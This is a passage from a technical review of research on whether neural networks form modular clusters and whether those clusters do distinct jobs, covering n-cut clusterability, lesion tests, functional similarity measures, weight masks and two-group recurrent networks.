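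For the small convolutional network, Filan and colleagues put the two images in separate input channels. The "different" networks had a lower average n-cut than the "same" networks in all four comparisons, but only four of the 20 "different" networks and none of the "same" networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles.

Perceptrons that computed 512 polynomials of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, gave a much clearer result. Each polynomial is a sum of some of the nine terms $x^a y^b$, where $a$ and $b$ are 0, 1 or 2, so a network can compute each term once, fairly independently of the others, and reuse it in many outputs. Without regularization, the pruned networks averaged 8.01 against 9.30, a difference of 11 percentage points, and 28 of the 30 networks across all training conditions had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. Because the task was built to have reusable parts, this is the paper's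 best evidence that such parts can affect the wiring. The paper does not include a test of whether particular clusters computed particular terms.

If regions of a network specialize in different types of input, a network trained on a mixture of two datasets should have a lower n-cut than networks trained on either dataset alone. This last prediction failed when Filan and colleagues mixed MNIST with LINES, a dataset of white vertical lines labeled by their number. Without dropout, the average n-cut was 8.88 on MNIST, 7.36 on LINES and 8.26 on the "separate" mixture, in which five classes came from each dataset. It was 7.96 on a second mixture, in which every class contained both kinds of image. With dropout, the values for both mixtures again fell between those for the two datasets.

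The 2020 paper had tried more combinations, with four clusters, and five of its 12 mixtures fit the prediction, including all four mixtures of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the separate version without dropout, for example, the average was 1.59, against 2.00 for MNIST and 2.06 for CIFAR-10. The 2021 paper kept only the mixtures of MNIST and LINES, where the prediction always failed.

These failures are weaker evidence against specialization than they seem. The mixture experiments compared raw n-cuts without shuffles, so differences in weight sizes could hide differences in how the weights are arranged. Both datasets also use the same 784 pixels, where half of the perceptron's connections start. Even if the hidden neurons divided perfectly into a group for digits and a group for lines, most pixels would need connections to both, which would raise the n-cut. Side-by-side images don't have this problem,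 because each pixel belongs to only one of the two images.

Filan's thesis sums up the work on datasets as "ambiguous results that are not predicted by any simple theory". That seems right, although the random-label experiments are less ambiguous than the rest.

### Why two clusters fail

The choice of 12 clusters is arbitrary, so Filan and colleagues also report results for pruned perceptrons divided into two, four, seven and ten clusters, with ten networks and 320 shuffles per network. For MNIST, the table gives the share of edge weight leaving a typical cluster in shuffled networks minus the share in trained networks, in percentage points. A positive number means the trained networks are more clusterable.

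| Clusters | Without dropout | Below all shuffles | With dropout | Below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 of 10 | −0.5 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 7 of 10 | 5.0 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 10 of 10 | 7.0 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 10 of 10 | 7.3 | 10 of 10 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 5 of 5 | 7.5 | 5 of 5 |

The number of clusters hardly matters once it reaches seven. With only two clusters, the effect disappears, and trained and shuffled networks both had an n-cut of about 0.33. Fashion-MNIST gave the same null result. Filan and colleagues concluded only that their findings should hold when the number of clusters is not too small.

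The likely reason is the split by depth between the first and second hidden layers, which has a predicted n-cut of about 0.34. Other divisions might have a similar n-cut, so the inference needs a stricter test.

Shuffling can test whether the clusters are whole layers, because it doesn't change the n-cut of an exact cut between layers. If the algorithm always made the same cut between layers, every shuffle of a network would have the same score as the trained network. But the shuffles have a standard deviation of 0.003, and their average differs from the trained average by up to 0.009, so the clusters can't consist of exactly the same whole layers every time. Still, the deviations are at most about 3% of the score, as one would expect if the boundary mostly follows a layer and a few neurons end up on the wrong side.

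A table in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* gives more direct evidence. It shows how the hidden neurons of one Fashion-MNIST network divide into ten clusters. Five of the clusters together contain nearly 99% of the first hidden layer, 15% of the second, and none of the third or fourth. The other five contain the rest. The strongest boundary in this network is therefore roughly between the first and second hidden layers, which matches the depth explanation. Because the table covers one network with ten clusters, it makes a depth split likely at two clusters but doesn't prove it, as a list of the layers in each cluster of a two-way split would.

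The same table shows why more clusters help. Four clusters run side by side through the second, third and fourth hidden layers. The largest of them holds 46% of the second layer, 53% of the third and 41% of the fourth. Shuffling can break up groups like these, but it can't remove a boundary between layers.

With two clusters, minimizing the n-cut would fail to find even a perfect division of the hidden layers. Suppose the hidden neurons and outputs formed two equal groups with no connections between them, both groups used every pixel, and weights had the same average size throughout the network. Half of the weight from the pixels would cross between the groups, giving an n-cut of 0.50. The cut by depth has a lower n-cut, 0.34, so the algorithm should return that instead. The null result at two clusters is therefore poor evidence against parallel groups.

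The CIFAR-10 results complicate this account. The 2020 paper found that nine of ten CIFAR-10 perceptrons had lower two-way n-cuts than all their shuffles, both with and without dropout. Without dropout, the average was 0.306 for the trained networks and 0.313 for the shuffles. A cut exactly between layers would give a network and its shuffles the same n-cut, so at least some of the improvement must come from neurons assigned across the boundary. However, the difference is about a third of a percentage point of edge weight, and the same networks mostly failed the test with four or more clusters.

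### Later measurements

The evidence for relative clusterability in ordinary image networks still comes mainly from the group that first reported it. Aswani and Sethi (2020), in *Activation Functions*, ran a small outside check of the first version of the work, using four clusters, no pruning and one network per condition. Their ReLU networks had n-cuts of 2.37 on MNIST and 2.13 on Fashion-MNIST, slightly below the original ranges of 2.42–2.47 and 2.17–2.19. They reproduced the approximate scores but did not compare them with scores for shuffled weights, so they did not test whether training arranges the weights in clusters.

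Aswani and Sethi report that dropout lowers the n-cut, but it rose in two of their eight comparisons. Replacing ReLU with the sigmoid, a smooth function that levels off at 0 and 1, lowered the n-cut in all eight. For example, it fell from 2.37 to 2.10 on MNIST without dropout. Because they did not compare against shuffled weights, this could simply reflect a more uneven distribution of weights.

More recent work gives less reason to expect networks to form separate parts by default. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) applied a modified version of the 2021 method to layers of trained networks, and the clusters remained enmeshed. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* used a task with independent parts and added noise to each neuron in proportion to some power of its activity. The wiring became more modular as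 that power rose from 0 to 2. At 0, where the noise does not depend on activity, the wiring was not modular even though the task had independent parts. This seems to conflict with the paired-image and polynomial results, but the networks, tasks and measures all differ, so none of these results refutes the others.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes the evidence on function as similarly mixed. Some networks contain groups of functionally specialized neurons, but in most transformer-based models, and in networks with smooth activation functions that level off, individual neurons respond to combinations of features without clear specialization. The sigmoid is one such function. If the description also holds for image perceptrons, Aswani and Sethi's sigmoid networks would have more clusterable wiring but less specialized neurons than their ReLU networks.

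## Testing whether clusters do distinct jobs

Researchers have looked for distinct functions in three ways. Hod and colleagues remove groups of clustered neurons one at a time, measure how much performance drops, and check whether the neurons in a group respond to the same features. Lange and colleagues group neurons by their behavior rather than their wiring. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, start with a sub-task and look for the weights that perform it.

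### Comparing clusters with random groups of neurons

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* included exploratory measurements of how much a network relies on each cluster, and Hod and colleagues turned the idea into a statistical test. They divide small networks into 16 clusters and ImageNet classifiers into 32. A cluster can span several layers, and different layers tend to represent different things, so they split each cluster by layer and test each piece, called a subcluster, separately. They compare each subcluster with 19 random groups of the same number of neurons from the same layer. Without this control, large subclusters would look important just because removing more neurons usually does more damage. They leave out subclusters that contain a single neuron or a whole layer.

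A group's importance is the accuracy the network loses on test images when all weights into and out of the group are set to zero. If accuracy falls from 98% to 91%, the group's importance is 7 percentage points. Removing a group should lower accuracy if the network needs a sub-task that only that group performs.

Coherence is harder to measure, and Hod and colleagues try three approaches. One uses the same lesions but looks at each class separately. If $\Delta_i$ is the accuracy lost on class $i$, the class-wise range is

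$$\max_i \Delta_i - \min_i \Delta_i.$$

If removing a group lowers accuracy by 40 points on sevens and doesn't affect other digits, the group has a range of 40. A group whose removal lowers accuracy by 10 points on every digit has a range of zero, although it may be more important overall.

Feature visualization can also test a group of neurons, by adjusting an image's pixels step by step to make the group's activations as large as possible. The visualization score is the sum of the absolute values of the group's pre-ReLU activations on the final image. One image can activate all the neurons strongly if they detect related features, but if the features are unrelated, an image that activates some neurons strongly will have little effect on the rest. Negative activations count as much as positive ones, so a group can score well even if the image excites half of its neurons and suppresses the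 other half.

The last measure is the entropy of the class probabilities that the whole network predicts for this image. Low entropy means the network is confident in one class, which suggests that the group serves a particular class.

### The Fisher statistic and the effect measure

Each subcluster takes a rank among 20 groups, itself and its 19 random counterparts. Hod and colleagues convert the rank to a percentile $p$, from 0.025 for a subcluster that beats every random group to 0.975 for one that loses to all of them. The Fisher statistic for a network with $n$ subclusters is

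$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i.$$

If subclusters were no different from random groups, every rank would be equally likely and $F$ would average 0.98. A subcluster ranked first adds 3.69 to the sum and one ranked last adds 0.03, so $F$ depends mostly on how many subclusters rank near the top. To test significance, Hod and colleagues compare $2nF$ with a chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, then correct for the number of tests they ran.

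The effect measure uses sizes instead of ranks. If $x_i$ is a subcluster's score and $\mu_i$ is the average score of its random groups, the measure is

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2x_i}{x_i+\mu_i}.$$

A subcluster contributes 1 if its score matches that of its random groups and 0 if its score is zero. No subcluster can contribute more than 2.

The two statistics can disagree. Suppose a network has ten subclusters. For four of them, removing the subcluster lowers accuracy more than removing any of its random groups, and three times as much as the average one. For the other six, removing the subcluster lowers accuracy less than removing any of its random groups, and a fifth as much as the average one. Then $F$ is 1.49, well above chance, but $E$ is only 0.80. Hod and colleagues count such a case as a positive result because the clustering has found some specialized groups, even though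 the typical group is not specialized. That is reasonable for finding groups worth a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for saying that the whole network consists of specialized parts.

The effect measure $E$ is also biased downward because its formula compresses high scores. A group three times as important as average adds only 0.5, while a group with no importance subtracts 1. In this example, $E$ is below 1 even though removing a subcluster reduces accuracy by 1.32 times as much, on average, as removing a random group. Even random groups would score below 1 if their importance varied. For example, if half of them had no effect on accuracy when removed and the other half had twice the average effect, their $E$ would be 0.67. An $E$ clearly above 1 is therefore good evidence that clusters matter, but an $E$ below 1 is only weak evidence that they don't.

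### Important and coherent, but not by class

The table gives Fisher statistics for clusters from the weight graph of the whole network. Blank cells mark tests that Hod and colleagues did not report.

| Network | Importance | Class-wise range | Visualization score | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 | 0.91 | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
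| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 2.12 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 0.49 | 1.72 | 1.19 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | | | 1.91 | 1.03 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.13 | | |

VGG-16 has the highest importance score, with an $F$ of 2.54. This corresponds to a geometric mean percentile of about 8, compared with 38 by chance. The effect measure is 1.21, so removing a cluster reduces accuracy by about 50% more than removing a random group does. The clusters are also coherent by visualization score, at 1.72, but the effect measure is 1.04, an advantage of only about 9% over random groups. Their class-wise range score is just 0.49, so removing a cluster damages the classes more evenly than removing random neurons does.

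Other networks and clustering methods gave similar results. Hod and colleagues built clusters from weights or from activity, and clustered either the whole network at once or each layer with its neighbors. Of the 20 combinations of network and method tested for each measure, importance was significantly above chance in 19 and visualization score in 15, compared with two for class-wise range and four for output entropy. The one nonsignificant result for importance and four of the five for visualization score came from the small convolutional network. That network was also rarely more clusterable than its shuffled versions, at least in the networks that Filan and colleagues trained.

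Clusters seldom match classes, as one would expect. A hidden layer that detects wheels helps with both cars and trucks, so it makes sense to group wheel detectors together instead of duplicating them for each class. The class-wise range is also a crude measure, because it depends on only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the most and least affected.

The VGG trained on CIFAR-10 has an effect measure of only 0.41 for class-wise range, although its $F$ of 2.12 makes it look like an exception. A few subclusters probably matter much more for some classes than for others, while most have very little class-specific effect.

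Hod and colleagues found no clear overall difference between weight graphs and activity graphs, which surprised them because weights contain no direct information about the network's activity when it runs. But individual networks showed large differences. On the CIFAR-10 VGG, whole-network clusters from activity had a visualization score of 2.34 and an effect measure of 1.33, compared with 1.46 and 0.87 for clusters from weights. On VGG-16, the clusters from weights were more important, with 2.54 against 1.89 for those from activity.

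The activity graph has an unfair advantage in the visualization test, because it groups neurons whose activations rise and fall together, and the test measures whether one image can drive them together. The weight graph shares some of this advantage, because it groups neurons in the same layer through their shared connections, and neurons with the same inputs are easier to drive with a single image. So a high visualization score shows that the neurons have something in common, but this may be little more than shared inputs.

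The importance test needs a stricter control too. The random groups match a subcluster's size and layer but not its total edge weight. If clustering collects neurons with large weights, removing them will do more damage whether or not they share a sub-task. Random groups with about the same total weight would test for this. Setting weights to zero can also cause damage unrelated to lost information. If a neuron's activation is close to 5 on every image, the next layer was trained with that nearly constant input, and removing it shifts the total input to every neuron it connects to. Replacing each activation with its average across images would avoid this problem.

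In one experiment, Hod and colleagues trained perceptrons on a task with an obvious division of labor, adding two digits shown side by side. They then mapped which pixels each first-layer cluster responded to. Almost all the clusters favored one half of the image, more clearly than random groups did. This is the study's best match between clusters and a sub-task a person can name, though Hod and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a main result. It also concerns only the first layer, where the half of the image a neuron uses can already be read from its weights.

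Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) combined the wiring and function tests in a workshop paper, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, and concluded that image classifiers are "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". "Highly" is generous, because in the six ImageNet classifiers that Filan and colleagues measured, the share of edge weight leaving a typical cluster was at most about five percentage points lower than in shuffled copies. Hod and colleagues are more careful about function, and note that their method doesn't identify a group's sub-task or how groups work together.

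Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether separate wiring leads to separate functions by training networks with a penalty on connections between clusters. These networks showed no more task specialization than ordinary ones, but they did form smaller circuits, the subnetworks that account for a model's behavior on one task.

### Grouping neurons by their inputs or their effects

Lange and colleagues doubt that wiring is the right starting point, because two parts of a network may have distinct functions and still need to share information. For example, knowing what an object is helps to locate it in a cluttered scene. They therefore compute the functional similarity between each pair of neurons in a layer and use it as an edge weight. A module is then a group of neurons with similar functions, however they are connected.

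They define similarity in four ways. Let $h_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$, and let the bar denote its average over $K$ test images $x_k$. The simplest measure is the size of the covariance between two neurons' activations:

$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\Big|\sum_{k}\big(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\big)\big(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\big)\Big|.$$

The next measure asks whether two neurons react to the same small changes in an image. It multiplies their sensitivities to each pixel $x_p$ and adds up the products, where the angle brackets denote an average over images:

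$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij} = \Big|\Big\langle \sum_p \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_p}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_p}\Big\rangle\Big|.$$

Both of these are upstream measures. Of the two downstream measures, one compares the neurons' effects on each of the network's outputs $y_o$, and the other uses the error $L$:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \Big|\Big\langle \sum_o \frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j}\Big\rangle\Big|, \qquad S^{\text{loss}}_{ij} = \Big|\Big\langle \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\Big\rangle\Big|.$$

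The second derivative in the last formula shows how much one neuron's effect on the error depends on the other's activation. Each of the four measures also has a normalized version, making eight in all, which divides by $\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}$ so that a few highly active neurons can't dominate.

Two neurons can be similar upstream and different downstream. Suppose neurons A and B both respond to a loop at the top of a digit. A small increase in A raises the output for "eight" by twice that amount and leaves "nine" unchanged, while the same increase in B raises "nine" by twice that amount and leaves "eight" unchanged. Their activations rise and fall together, so their covariance is high, but their output similarity is 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. Conversely, a neuron that detects upright strokes and one that detects slanted strokes may rarely be active together, but both may raise the output for "one".

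For each measure, Lange and colleagues search for the partition of a layer that maximizes Q. Their main experiment used perceptrons with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST with 30 settings of L1 regularization, L2 regularization and dropout. Dropout raised Q more than either weight penalty did, especially for the upstream measures. The researchers had predicted that dropout would lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons.

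The number of clusters hardly changed, so Q rose because the contrast between clusters grew. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes the neurons within a cluster behave almost identically, so that if one is switched off, another can provide the same information. They suggest that this may also explain the effect of dropout on the wiring that Filan and colleagues measured. If so, the large differences for pruned networks with dropout are partly due to redundant neurons rather than to clusters doing separate jobs.

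The explanation is plausible, but Q alone can't establish it. Lange and colleagues rescale the similarities in each layer so that they add up to 1, so Q rises in the same way whether neurons within a cluster become more alike or neurons in different clusters become less alike. Lesions would distinguish these cases. If the neurons are copies, removing one should do little damage and removing the whole cluster should do much more.

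Dropout had a much weaker effect in networks with 256 neurons per layer, and a stronger effect on the upstream measures in networks with five hidden layers. L1 regularization had a surprisingly weak effect. In the wider networks, stronger L1 regularization seemed to raise Q for the downstream measures, but too much of it quickly made the networks inaccurate.

As noted earlier, the upstream and downstream measures mostly put different neurons together. This could have been an artifact of the near-ties that are common when maximizing Q. To rule that out, Lange and colleagues took the best partition for one measure and scored it on the similarities from another. If $A$ and $B$ are the similarity matrices and $P_A$ and $P_B$ are their best partitions, the transfer score is

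$$\frac{Q(A, P_B) + Q(B, P_A)}{2}.$$

If two partitions differed only because they were near-ties, they would still transfer well. The transfer scores followed the same pattern as the direct comparison, so near-ties alone don't explain the disagreement.

Comparing trained and untrained networks helps show which agreements between measures come from training. The downstream measures already agreed before training, while most of the agreement among the upstream measures appeared only afterward. The number of clusters was also similar in trained and untrained networks, usually between two and six per layer. Lange and colleagues attribute that number to the MNIST images more than to anything the networks learned.

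These results complicate any claim that a cluster "has a function". Hod and colleagues' visualization score is an upstream test and lesioning is a downstream one, so a cluster could pass one and fail the other even if both tests are accurate. Béna and Goodman compare inferring a brain area's function from correlated activity to looking at a car's speedometer, which tracks the car's speed but doesn't cause it. A group of neurons can likewise track a feature that the network never uses.

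All of these networks were small perceptrons that classify digits, and Lange and colleagues point out that this task may have no useful modular solution. Upstream and downstream groups might match more closely in larger networks trained on tasks that divide more clearly into parts.

### Finding the weights that a sub-task needs

Csordás and colleagues argue that neurons are the wrong unit for studying function, because two sub-tasks can share a neuron but use different weights, in which case the neuron does little more than pass signals along. They therefore look for the individual weights that a sub-task requires.

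Their method begins with a trained network and never changes its weights. It learns a mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero:

1. Choose a sub-task, such as all the addition problems in a mixture of addition and multiplication.
2. Give every weight $w_i$ an adjustable number $l_i$. On each training step, keep the weight with probability $\sigma(l_i) = 1/(1+e^{-l_i})$ and otherwise set it to zero. This probability starts at 0.9.
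3. Adjust the $l_i$ to reduce the error on the sub-task plus a penalty, $\alpha\sum_i l_i$, which pushes the network to drop weights it doesn't need.
4. At the end, keep every weight whose probability is above 0.5.

The mask either keeps or removes each weight, because a mask that could also shrink or enlarge weights might give the network a new function. These all-or-nothing choices have no useful gradient, so the training procedure treats them as smooth when it computes adjustments to the mask.

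The overlap between two sub-tasks can be measured as the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one mask. If addition needs 100 weights, multiplication needs 380, and they share 80, the overlap is 80/400 = 0.2. Dividing by the size of the smaller mask instead gives 80/100 = 0.8, which shows that multiplication reuses most of addition's weights. Csordás and colleagues trust a different test more, in which they invert a mask so that it removes only the weights it originally kept. If two sub-tasks use separate weights, removing the weights for one should leave performance on the other intact.

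They tested whether a network specializes, using different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses the same weights when it performs the same function in two places. To test specialization, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with a separate input specifying the operation. To test reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with different input and output neurons for each. The networks were perceptrons and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they store. The table shows average accuracy after removing the weights for one sub-task.

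| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that sub-task | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | addition | 13% | 69% |
| Perceptron | multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM | addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Perceptron | first sum | 20% | 94% |
| Perceptron | second sum | 21% | 92% |
| LSTM | first sum | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | second sum | 2% | 99% |

Addition and multiplication are only partly separate. Their masks overlapped least in the hidden layers and most near the inputs and outputs, which both operations use. With only the weights for addition, the perceptron added even when the input specified multiplication, which suggests a fairly self-contained adder. The LSTM mostly gave answers that were neither the sum nor the product. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so removing them also removed many of the weights that addition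 used.

The networks learned addition twice, using almost completely separate weights for the two sums. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on whether two sub-tasks have the same inputs and outputs than on whether they require the same computation. As a check, they edited a trained perceptron so that its hidden layers could not distinguish the two sums. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers, which shows that the method can detect sharing when it exists.

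They found little reuse on a harder problem too. A perceptron learned 11 versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different fixed order. Only the first layer has to change between versions, so the later layers could stay the same. But new versions shared less than 20% of their weights with earlier ones until the network ran out of free weights.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find one module per function. Two copies of an adder violate Hod and colleagues' condition that only one group performs each sub-task. A clustering algorithm might still separate the copies neatly, and a low n-cut would then reflect duplication.

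### Weights that serve a single class

Csordás and colleagues also studied convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one mask on all ten classes, then one on each set of nine. The weights into the output layer stayed the same, so any difference had to come from the layers that detect features. When they left a class out of a mask's training, accuracy on that class fell by 40–60% in the simpler network, and accuracy on the others hardly changed. With a mask trained without airplanes, the network often classified airplanes as birds or ships, whose images also tend to have blue backgrounds.

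This result is compatible with that of Hod and colleagues, who found almost no class-specific clusters, although the two seem to conflict. The masks show that some weights matter for only one class, but those weights may be scattered over many clusters. If so, removing any single cluster will affect all classes somewhat. Class-specific weights are also easier to find with masks, which are selected using class labels, than with clustering, which uses no labels.

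A weight is "class-specific" here only in the sense that the other nine classes can do without it. The mask removes it even if those classes normally make some use of it. Redundancy may inflate the effect. If dropout leaves a network with several copies of an airplane detector, a mask trained without airplanes can remove them all. This would fit the finding that networks with dropout lost more accuracy on the missing class.

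In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) pursue a similar aim by extracting the connections behind each output category of an image classifier. Béna and Goodman use masks on networks built from two groups of neurons and control how separate the groups are.

### What a mask cannot prove

A mask shows that the remaining weights are enough for a sub-task, but not that the network needs them. Csordás and colleagues found this when they repeated the two-sum experiment but removed the first sum's weights only from the perceptron's hidden layers, leaving all the input and output weights in place. The network still computed both sums with about 90% accuracy. It apparently contained several subnetworks that could each do the job, and the mask had isolated only one of them. Csordás and colleagues could not fully explain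 the behavior.

Masks can also create a function instead of finding an existing one. Zhou and colleagues had shown that choosing which weights to keep in an untrained network, without changing any of them, can produce a fairly good classifier. To check for this, Csordás and colleagues applied their masks to only half of a network's layers. If masking had produced a new computation, the masked half should no longer work with the unmasked half. Accuracy fell only a little, except in a very large perceptron on the two-sum task, where they suspect that the mask cut some of the redundant pathways in half.

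The results also depend on the penalty $\alpha$. If it is too low, the masks keep unnecessary weights and the sub-tasks seem to share more weights than they do, while a penalty that is too high removes weights that matter. Csordás and colleagues raise $\alpha$ until performance on the full task starts to fall, then reduce it slightly. The exact value made little difference, but network size mattered because networks with little spare capacity share more weights. An overlap measured in one network is therefore weak evidence of how much the same sub-tasks would share in another.

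Repeated training runs produce similar masks, at least without dropout. Two masks for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes overlapped by 93% on average. But this doesn't rule out redundancy, because the training procedure might select the same copy every time.

### Backup copies and sub-tasks without names

Redundancy can make a cluster look more or less important, depending on where the copies are. Suppose a network has two groups of edge detectors and needs only one of them. Its accuracy stays at 98% if either group is removed but falls to 60% if both are. If the groups are in different clusters, each cluster has an importance of zero. If they are in the same cluster, that cluster has an importance of 38 points. Removing clusters in pairs would reveal the redundancy, and this is practical because 32 clusters form only 496 pairs. It would still miss functions with copies in three or more clusters.

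Hod and colleagues offer two reasons to think that redundancy doesn't explain all their results. First, activity-based clusters should pick up copies more easily than weight-based ones, but they weren't reliably more important or coherent. Second, the researchers report that VGGs trained without dropout or L2 regularization, which should contain fewer copies, often scored higher.

The second argument relies on a table that contains an error. The paper gives the same numbers for these networks in the lesion tests and the visualization tests, so at least one set must be a copying error. If the numbers belong to the lesion tests, the effect measures for importance rise under all four clustering methods, as Hod and colleagues argue. If they belong to the visualization tests, the Fisher statistics for visualization score fall under all four methods, for example from 2.67 to 1.76 for activity clusters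 within layers. That would suggest that much of the coherence came from copies.

Sub-tasks that nobody would think to name are harder to detect. Csordás and colleagues found one kind in networks trained on SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network has to translate into moves. They trained networks on all the commands, then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked networks did much worse on commands that combined "jump" with other words, although the same rules apply to every verb. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output layer's weights for the "jump" move. The network had evidently used separate weights for particular combinations of words, which no programmer would choose to do. Csordás and colleagues could detect this only because the dataset included a suitable subset.

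A perceptron that memorizes random labels might use each group of neurons to memorize an arbitrary batch of images. Removing a group would reduce accuracy on its batch, but those images would be spread across all ten classes, so the class-wise range would be close to zero. The visualization score might be high, but the image that produced it would mean nothing to a person. One could instead record which individual images each lesion affects, without using class labels. Someone would still have to work out what those images have in common, if anything.

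Rare sub-tasks are also easy to overlook because all of Lange and colleagues' measures are averages over the test images. Two neurons that work together on 1% of images and do unrelated things on the rest will look dissimilar. Lesions have the same weakness, since removing a group of neurons that matters for only one image in a thousand can lower accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A safety team looking for the neurons behind an occasional harmful behavior would need to know what the behavior was and have test inputs that trigger it.

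## How separate the wiring must be before the parts specialize

Béna and Goodman set how separate the wiring of their two-digit network was by hand before training, then measured how far each part had specialized. Studies that use lesions or masks start from a trained network, where nobody chose the separation. Béna and Goodman's study first appeared in 2021, and the version published in 2025 uses smaller networks and partly different measures.

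### Two digits and one bit

The network has two groups of recurrent neurons, with 100 neurons per group in the first version and 25 in the published one. Each group is fully connected internally, and a fraction $p$ of the possible connections in each direction links the two groups. In the main experiment, each group receives an image of one handwritten digit and has its own outputs. The network runs for two to five time steps, so the groups have time to exchange signals, and its answer comes from the group with the largest output value.

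The correct answer depends on parity. If both digits are even or both are odd, the network should name the first digit, and otherwise the second. For 0 and 3, the answer is 3. (The published formula swaps the two cases, but the networks learned to name both the chosen digit and the other one, so the convention doesn't matter.)

The group that receives the 3 has to recognize it and get a signal for whether the other digit is odd or even. The signal for "even" is enough for it to compute the answer, so it doesn't need to identify the other digit as 0. Parity takes one bit, whereas identifying one of ten digits takes about 3.3. The groups can therefore divide the work cleanly even if very few connections join them. With more connections, training can also find solutions in which both groups represent both digits.

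### From connection density to Q

If each group has $n$ neurons, it has $n^2$ internal connections, counting those from a neuron to itself. Another $pn^2$ connections run in each direction between the groups. The share of connections inside groups is therefore $2n^2/(2n^2 + 2pn^2) = 1/(1+p)$. Random rewiring would put half of them inside, because the groups are equal in size and density. The modularity score is the difference:

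$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}.$$

| $p$ | Q | Share inside groups | Connections each way, 100 neurons | Connections each way, 25 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 10,000 | 625 |
| 0.176 | 0.35 | 85% | 1,760 | 110 |
| 0.11 | 0.40 | 90% | 1,100 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 99% | 100 | 6 |
| 0.0016 | 0.498 | 99.8% | 16 | 1 |

With two groups, Q can't exceed 0.5, and near that limit even large changes in wiring barely change Q. Going from 0.40 to 0.49 means removing ten of every eleven connections between the groups. A graph of specialization against Q will therefore tend to rise steeply near 0.5, even if specialization increases steadily each time the number of these connections halves. Béna and Goodman also plot their results against $p$ on a logarithmic scale and find the relationship clearer there.

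Unlike the scores for dense networks, this Q is calculated from the number of connections, not their trained weights. The two groups are also chosen in advance, so Q can't be inflated by searching for a good partition.

### Specialization appears late

In the first version, Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. First, they froze the trained network and retrained a readout, through a bottleneck of five neurons, to name each digit from one group's activity. Second, they learned weight masks for each digit and compared how much of each group the masks kept. Third, they tested whether a group's activity was more similar for inputs that shared its own digit than for inputs that shared the other digit. Two measures rose only above a Q of 0.49, and the other only above about 0.4. At 0.35, the groups showed little or no specialization. With groups of 100 neurons, a Q of 0.49 still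 leaves 100 connections in each direction between the groups, although the task requires them to communicate only one bit.

The published version keeps the retrained readout, now called probing, and the correlation measure, but replaces the masks with a lesion test. All three feed into the same score. If $M(m,k)$ is the result for group $m$ and digit $k$, and $b$ is the value expected by chance, then

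$$\bar M(m,k) = \frac{M(m,k)-b}{1-b}, \qquad F^m = \bar M(m,0) - \bar M(m,1), \qquad F = \frac{|F^0 - F^1|}{2}.$$

Suppose a probe on one group correctly predicts that group's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 37% of the time. Chance is 10%, so the normalized accuracies are 0.9 and 0.3, and the group's preference is 0.6. If the other group has the same accuracies with the digits swapped, $F$ is 0.6. If both groups prefer the same digit by the same amount, $F$ is 0.

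With a perfect division of labor, $F$ would be about 0.89 rather than 1, because each group would encode the other digit's parity, which lets a probe identify that digit correctly one time in five. The actual networks specialized only weakly at moderate separation, even above a Q of 0.4, and all three measures rose sharply only near the maximum Q.

The agreement between the measures is reassuring, but the measures are not fully independent. The lesion test trains a new readout to name the digits from both groups, then removes one group's activity. Like probing, it shows where information about a digit can be found, but not whether the network uses that information for the parity task. Accuracy on the parity task rose with $p$, so the most specialized networks were also the least accurate.

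### Data, resources and time

The 2025 version also varies the data, the size of the groups and the routes into and out of the network. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits equal more often, specialization fell, and at high covariance it disappeared. When the digits often match, each group's own digit carries a good deal of information about the other. Specialization was stronger when the groups received letters from two separate subsets of the alphabet, so that learning to recognize one set helped less with the other.

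Scarce resources encouraged specialization, but which resource mattered depended on the inputs. When each group received only its own digit, information about the other digit had to come through the connections between the groups, and specialization depended mainly on the number of those connections. When both groups received both digits, specialization was lower overall and depended mainly on group size. The groups began to specialize when each was too small to recognize both digits by itself.

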